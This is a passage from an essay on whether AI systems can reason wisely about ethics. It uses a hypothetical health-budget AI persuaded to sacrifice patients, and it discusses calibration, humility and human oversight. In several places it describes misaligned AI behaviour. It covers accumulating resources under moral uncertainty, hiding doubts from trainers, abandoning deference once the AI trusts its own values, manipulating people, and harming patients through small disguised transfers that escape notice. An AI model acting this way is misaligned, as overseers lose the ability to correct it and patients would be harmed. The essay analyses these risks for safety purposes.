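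How much an argument for a conclusion should raise an AI's confidence depends on how often the AI would find such an argument if the conclusion were true, and how often if it were false. Suppose those figures are 80% and 20%, and the AI initially gave the conclusion a 2% probability. The argument is four times as likely to turn up if the conclusion is true, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the AI should multiply its odds by four. The odds rise from 2:98 to 8:98, which is a probability of 8/106, or about 7.5%.

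Now suppose the system argues so well that it finds a convincing case for 70% of false conclusions. Such a case is then only 80/70, or 1.14, times as likely to turn up for a true conclusion as for a false one. The odds become 2.29 to 98, and the probability that the conclusion is true rises only to about 2.3%.

In general, if *p* is the starting probability, *a* the chance of finding a convincing argument for a true conclusion and *b* the chance for a false one, the new probability is

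*pa*/(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The difference between 7.5% and 2.3% grows if the system keeps thinking. The table shows what happens when a system whose true value of *b* is 70% finds several independent, convincing arguments.

| Convincing arguments found | Belief if it assumes *b* is 20% | Belief if it knows *b* is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 25% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 57% | 3.0% |
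| 5 | 95% | 3.8% |

Both columns of the table use the same arguments and the same rule for weighing them. After five arguments, a system that underestimates its own talent for persuasion is nearly certain that it is permissible to sacrifice patients, while a system that knows about this talent has barely changed its view. Real arguments often share an assumption, in which case the later ones should count for less than they do in the table.

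A humble reasoner therefore needs to know not only that it could be wrong, but how often it convinces itself of false conclusions on questions of this kind. It also has to remember its failed attempts. If a single attempt has a 20% chance of producing a convincing argument for a false conclusion, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). A system that tries five times and remembers only its one success misleads itself as a skilled arguer would. Attempts to argue for true conclusions usually succeed much more often than one time in five, so if the system also remembered the four failures, it should lower its confidence in the conclusion from 2% to about 0.03%.

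More intelligence doesn't obviously help, because it makes a system better at finding arguments for both true and false conclusions. In people, intelligence is only weakly related to wisdom. The system also has to consider where an argument came from. A user who wants money for one hospital may have tried hundreds of arguments on a copy of the system and sent in the one that worked.

### From doubt to restraint

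A system can doubt a conclusion and still act on it. If it gives the conclusion a 7.5% chance of being right and simply maximises expected value, it will act whenever the gain if the conclusion is right would be more than about 12 times the loss if it is wrong. At 2.3%, the gain would have to be more than about 43 times the loss. Philosophical conclusions can easily imply gains that large, especially if they concern the happiness of everyone who will ever live. Good calibration would therefore make the system less likely to act, but wouldn't rule it out. Preventing the action would then depend on the bias toward inaction, which developers would have to build in separately.

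Noticing a problem is also a different skill from responding to it, since current AI agents can spot conflicting evidence and still give a confident answer.

The last premise, that holding back will turn out better, usually assumes that the AI can ask someone. This is reasonable for the health budget, because a minister can understand a proposal to sacrifice patients and will say no. But Carlsmith describes cases in which asking would fail. The decision might be too complicated for any human to follow, or there might be no time to ask. The AI's wording might also determine the answer. If the AI knows that people will say yes to one wording and no to another, it can't consult them neutrally, and whichever wording it chooses may be a form of manipulation.

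Carlsmith thinks that systematic manipulation by AI could be an existential catastrophe, though people don't yet understand well what separates manipulation from persuasion. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but it's much less clear whether emotional rhetoric is. An AI that wanted not to manipulate anyone would have to make this judgement constantly, and doing nothing isn't really an option in the middle of a conversation.

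### Can a system learn its own error rate?

A weather forecaster can check her confidence against the weather, but ethics has no comparable check. Carlsmith says researchers can observe where opinions converge, but that doesn't tell them whether the consensus is right. In the discussion of Wei Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), a critic writes that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. If a system never learns which of its ethical conclusions were false, it can't tell whether *b* is 20% or 70%.

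An AI could try to estimate how reliable its philosophical reasoning is from its performance in other subjects. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, describes a plan by Carl Shulman that begins with several superintelligent AIs that reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple theories. Researchers would see which AI did best on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science or forecasting, and then trust that AI's answers in philosophy.

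A developer could use the same idea to estimate *b*. Suppose a system tries to build a case for each of 50 false mathematical statements, without being told they are false, and ends up accepting 35 of them. Its *b* for mathematics is 70%, and it should be very wary of its arguments in ethics. A low figure would offer only limited reassurance about ethics, because, as Bentham's Bulldog concedes, good methods for checkable questions may not suit other questions, and someone may need the right moral intuitions to start with. Yax and colleagues' models also estimated their own accuracy less well on unfamiliar kinds of question.

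Bentham's Bulldog also proposes that human philosophers grade AI systems, that the best of these systems grade the next generation, and so on. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, and the proposal relies on this. The graders would judge the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusion. If quite different systems reached the same answer, that would be some evidence that it was true.

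Each round of grading rewards arguments that the graders find convincing. This might make the systems better at philosophy, but it might also make them more persuasive and so raise *b*. Checking whether the systems agree wouldn't reveal this if they had all learned from similar texts and graders. Fin Moorhouse, who interviews researchers for the research group Forethought, also doubts that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

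These methods can still catch a system that is badly overconfident on every subject, so developers have good reason to use them. They offer much less protection against a system that reasons very well about whatever can be checked but holds one false moral premise.

### Arguing humility away

Humility is itself a philosophical position, so a clever argument might persuade an AI to abandon it. The health-budget system might reason that its bad record comes from obscure questions about free will and infinity, but that adding up happiness is simple, so it can take its arguments at face value this time. If it accepts this after finding three arguments for sacrificing patients, its confidence that it should sacrifice them jumps from 3% to 57%.

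The system should be just as suspicious of arguments for making an exception. If it could find a plausible excuse for trusting itself in nearly any case, finding one here is little evidence that the exception is justified. But it has to apply this point using the same judgement it has just found an excuse to trust.

People sometimes solve this problem by not relying on their judgement in the moment. A recovering gambler may leave his bank card with his sister because he expects to think of a convincing reason for one last bet. He doesn't need to refute the reason, because he can't get at the money. An AI would need something similar, such as a limit on its actions that it can't remove even if it convinces itself that it should.

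### Doubting sound values too

Humility can also weaken beliefs that deserve to stay strong, as it may in people who start to wonder whether smoking really causes cancer. An AI would make the simplest version of this mistake if it moved every belief closer to 50%. If the health-budget system moved all its beliefs halfway to 50%, its confidence that sacrificing patients is permissible would rise from 2% to 26%, making it more dangerous.

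In the worked case, the system avoids this by doubting its new argument and leaving its old beliefs nearly unchanged. After hearing one convincing argument, it still gives a 97.7% chance to the ordinary view that it may not sacrifice patients. But this only helps if the ordinary view started at 98%, and some philosophers would say that a competent reasoner shouldn't be so sure about morality.

In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai argues that a competent AI should be uncertain about what values are and whether any moral claims are objectively true, because nobody has settled either question. Some possible answers conflict with serving humans. For example, if there is an objective morality, the AI should presumably follow it even when people want something else. An AI that takes this possibility seriously can't be completely sure that it ought to do what humans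 want.

Dai thinks such an AI might do what a morally uncertain person should do, which is to gather generally useful resources, avoid moral catastrophes in the meantime, and decide how to use the resources once moral philosophy has made more progress. This is a serious problem for the idea that doubt leads to restraint, because a system that accumulates money and computing power because it is unsure what is good could still do harm, even if it is humble in one sense.

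Dai expects that training may teach an AI to reason badly about philosophy if developers penalise it whenever its reasoning makes it less willing to serve people. It might decide that there are no objective moral truths because that is the most convenient view, or discuss moral uncertainty freely but never apply it to its own values. It might also keep its doubts and hide them.

One reader of Dai's essay suggests dividing the work among several systems. One would do philosophy without acting in the world, a second would use the results to plan on people's behalf, and others would be tools that only follow instructions. The reader isn't sure that this removes the conflict, and the planning system could still act on a false conclusion from the philosophical one. But people would have a chance to read the conclusion before the planning system used it.

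Another reply to the point about resources is that Dai's AI is humble about morality but apparently confident that it will be the right one to decide once the moral questions are answered. An AI that really doubts its values should also doubt that it would use the resources well later. That is a reason to leave them with people, or at least with several parties who can check one another.

### Popular errors and moral progress

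An AI that balances everyone's viewpoint will tend toward the prevailing opinion, which has often been terrible. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

The worked case has the same bias, because the starting figure of 2% depends on what the AI was taught. An AI in 1700 that had learned its moral views from the books of its day might have given a 2% chance to the claim that slavery is always wrong. An excellent argument for abolition would have raised that to 2.3%, the same increase that an equally convincing argument would have produced for a monstrous claim. The method gives the same result for a moral discovery and a moral disaster if both are shocking and both come with a good argument.

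Developers could introduce the same bias during training. A Forethought discussion of whether to leave important decisions to AI suggests that people might select against moral reasoning that leads to conclusions they find weird, and so lock in something mediocre.

Johnson and colleagues have a partial answer, since they want values to keep evolving and object to alignment because it might freeze today's values. An AI that reaches a shocking conclusion can also publish its argument instead of acting on it. The AI of 1700 could have explained why slavery was wrong and let people examine the case, without seizing any ships. This would have been slower than acting, and enslaved people would have suffered during the delay. But the same rule would also have restrained an AI with an equally persuasive but false theory, and nobody in 1700 could have been sure which kind of AI they had.

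That compromise weakens as AI gets better at persuasion, because publishing an argument is itself a drastic act if the system can predict how millions of people will respond to each version of it.

### Wise habits with bad aims

Wise habits can make harmful plans work better. An AI that wanted to divert a hospital's money could use perspective-taking to predict which auditor would object, and intellectual humility to notice where its plan might fail. Lees and Young's manipulator has the metacognition without the moral aims, and would be a more effective criminal than someone overconfident.

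Johnson and colleagues list as open questions whether people could use wise AI for malicious ends, and whether greater wisdom would reduce the problem or make it worse. They are fairly hopeful because people with wise metacognition tend to be more concerned with the common good. But the evidence for this link in humans is thin, and an AI might have the metacognitive habits without whatever connects them to concern for others in people.

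The objection is most damaging for an AI that treats its aims as fixed and uses metacognition only to achieve them. If the AI also asks whether its aims are right, the same habits give it some chance of discovering that they are bad. But this questioning could also lead a well-meaning AI to abandon good aims.

Johnson and colleagues accept that building wise AI would add risk if the alternative were to stop all AI progress, but they think it is clearly preferable to rapidly making AI more capable without wise metacognition. That comparison is fair for a system whose aims are roughly right or whose main fault is carelessness. If a system has a bad aim, the careless version might be safer because people could catch it more easily.

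### Solving philosophy first

Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, has long argued for a more fundamental approach based on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophers are doing and how they make progress. *What is "metaphilosophy" and how does it relate to AI safety?* explains that if people understood this well enough, they might write it down as a formal method and program it into what Dai calls a "white-box metaphilosophical AI". Such an AI would know what makes a philosophical argument good, so it wouldn't have to guess how far to trust one.

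This would be the best protection, but it doesn't exist. In 2023 Dai reported making little progress alone and finding almost nobody else working on the problem. Of four people Dai knew in AI safety, one expected to leave philosophical questions to uploads, which are copies of human minds running on computers, and another was confident in an idea but too busy to publish it. Dai says in a separate discussion of how to reflect on values that a solution would have to be convincing enough that everyone ends up agreeing with it. The critic who wants contact with reality doubts that there is one right way to do philosophy, and Dai considers it a definite possibility that there isn't.

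AI keeps getting better at subjects with checkable answers. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence must lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, maths and science. A lag seems likely because correct proofs are much easier to reward than correct moral conclusions.

In 2024 Cotton-Barratt and the research group AI Impacts ran a $25,000 essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy to attract more people to such questions. Cotton-Barratt uses "wisdom" to mean thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. A planner can be smart without being wise if each clever step follows well from the last but the planner forgets the plan's purpose and ends up working against it. A system could have wise metacognition in the psychologists' sense and still make this mistake if it never checked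 its plan as a whole.

AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* lists Rudolf Laine as the winner of the largest prize, for essays arguing that much of wisdom comes from stored experience, including the practices a culture passes on, and less from working out each problem afresh. David Manley, a philosopher on the jury, replied that following inherited practices is only sometimes wise, and that people need explicit reasoning to tell when. He also worried about trusting AI intuitions that nobody can explain. That worry seems justified for philosophical errors, because people who can read an argument may find its false premise.

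Gabriel Recchia's idea may have been the most practical of the winners. Recchia proposed building datasets to train and test models on skills such as detecting errors, recognising how they accumulate and identifying misleading statements. The datasets could help developers estimate how often a model accepts a bad argument, though they wouldn't contain the answers to moral questions. Another judge, Bradford Saad, who works on the risk that AI agents will cause catastrophes through philosophical errors, wanted more straightforward entries like this.

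### AI that does philosophy as people would

Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing independently, doesn't think people need to solve philosophy first. Carlsmith thinks philosophy matters for AI safety because people use it to extend familiar ideas to unfamiliar cases. For example, people know roughly what honesty requires between two friends, but an AI that talks to a million people at once, and can foresee how each will react, has to work out what honesty requires in that situation.

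There may be no objectively correct way to do this. Carlsmith therefore wants AI to do "human-like philosophy", meaning philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, even if other intelligent beings would do it differently. On this view, the health-budget system could make a mistake by extending people's idea of a good outcome in a way they would reject after thinking it through, even if there are no moral facts. People may disagree about that too, and Carlsmith takes no position on whose version of philosophy an AI should follow.

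Carlsmith separates being able to do such philosophy from being disposed to do it. A superintelligent system would understand how humans reason about manipulation, but it might not care. Wise metacognition has the same two parts, and tests that ask a model to analyse a dilemma mostly measure the ability. To influence the disposition, Carlsmith suggests training on good examples of people applying their principles to new cases, more than on academic papers. Researchers could also let AI systems reflect on their values, and even modify themselves, inside a secure environment to see where the reflection leads. That would at least reveal some mistaken conclusions before the system had the resources to act on them.

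Carlsmith also notes that recognising many of the worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone, escaping from its developers or lying about its motives, takes no sophisticated philosophy. He suggests that developers first build systems that reliably don't do these things, and then use those systems to help with the subtler questions, so that less depends on getting philosophy right early. The exception is manipulation, because these systems will already be in a position to manipulate the researchers they help.

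### Putting human oversight first

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is the closest thing in use to the gambler's arrangement with his sister. Anthropic published it in January and uses it to train its general-access Claude models. Much of it resembles what Johnson and colleagues want. Anthropic doesn't use "good values" to mean a fixed set of correct ones, and it generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules. It also hopes that Claude can behave ethically without resolving the hard questions of moral philosophy, as most decent people do.

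But Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine human oversight, even where its own ethics would favour doing so. For example, Claude shouldn't resist legitimate decisions to shut it down or replace it with a newly trained model. In passages quoted in Zvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic explains that it worries its attempt to give Claude good enough values will fail. Anthropic also sets some firm rules, which it calls "hard constraints", for especially high-stakes behaviour, though its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, acknowledges that rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw.

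Anthropic thinks firm rules make most sense when errors would be very harmful, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage people to manipulate the model. All three can apply to a philosophical error. Acting on a convincing argument for sacrificing patients could kill people, the system can't easily check its own judgement of the argument, and somebody may have designed the argument to fool it.

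Unlike humility, which holds a system back only when it suspects it is wrong, putting oversight first is supposed to make the system let people stop it even when it is certain it is right. The protection therefore doesn't depend on whether the system gives its conclusion a 2.3% or a 95% chance of being true. The two can also support each other, since a system that knows how easily it could convince itself of something false has a good reason to want others to be able to correct it.

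Prioritizing human correction also has weaknesses. Dai objects that people are not very competent at strategy or philosophy either, so an AI that accepts correction will often be corrected by someone who is wrong about something important. If the AI knows this, it may be hard to give it a reason to accept the correction. Anthropic's reason for accepting correction holds only while people can't verify an AI's values. An AI that became convinced its values were good might decide that this reason no longer applied to it, and so abandon its humility.

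In the discussion of *Claude's new constitution* on LessWrong, one commenter reports that some people prefer OpenAI's approach, which they describe as simply training models to obey orders. These people fear that Anthropic is giving its models long-term goals, which could make it easier for a model to conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good. The commenter doubts the difference is so large, because users will give an obedient model long-term goals through their instructions. An obedient model might also carry out its owner's philosophical errors, while one with its own ethical judgement might object.

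The constitution describes what Anthropic is aiming for, and training may not fully achieve it. The document also doesn't fully fit some of Anthropic's specialised models. People can correct a mistake only if they find out about it. They would probably notice if the health-budget system announced that it was going to sacrifice patients, but they might not if it applied the same principle by moving small sums away from the sickest patients each month, with a reasonable explanation for every transfer.
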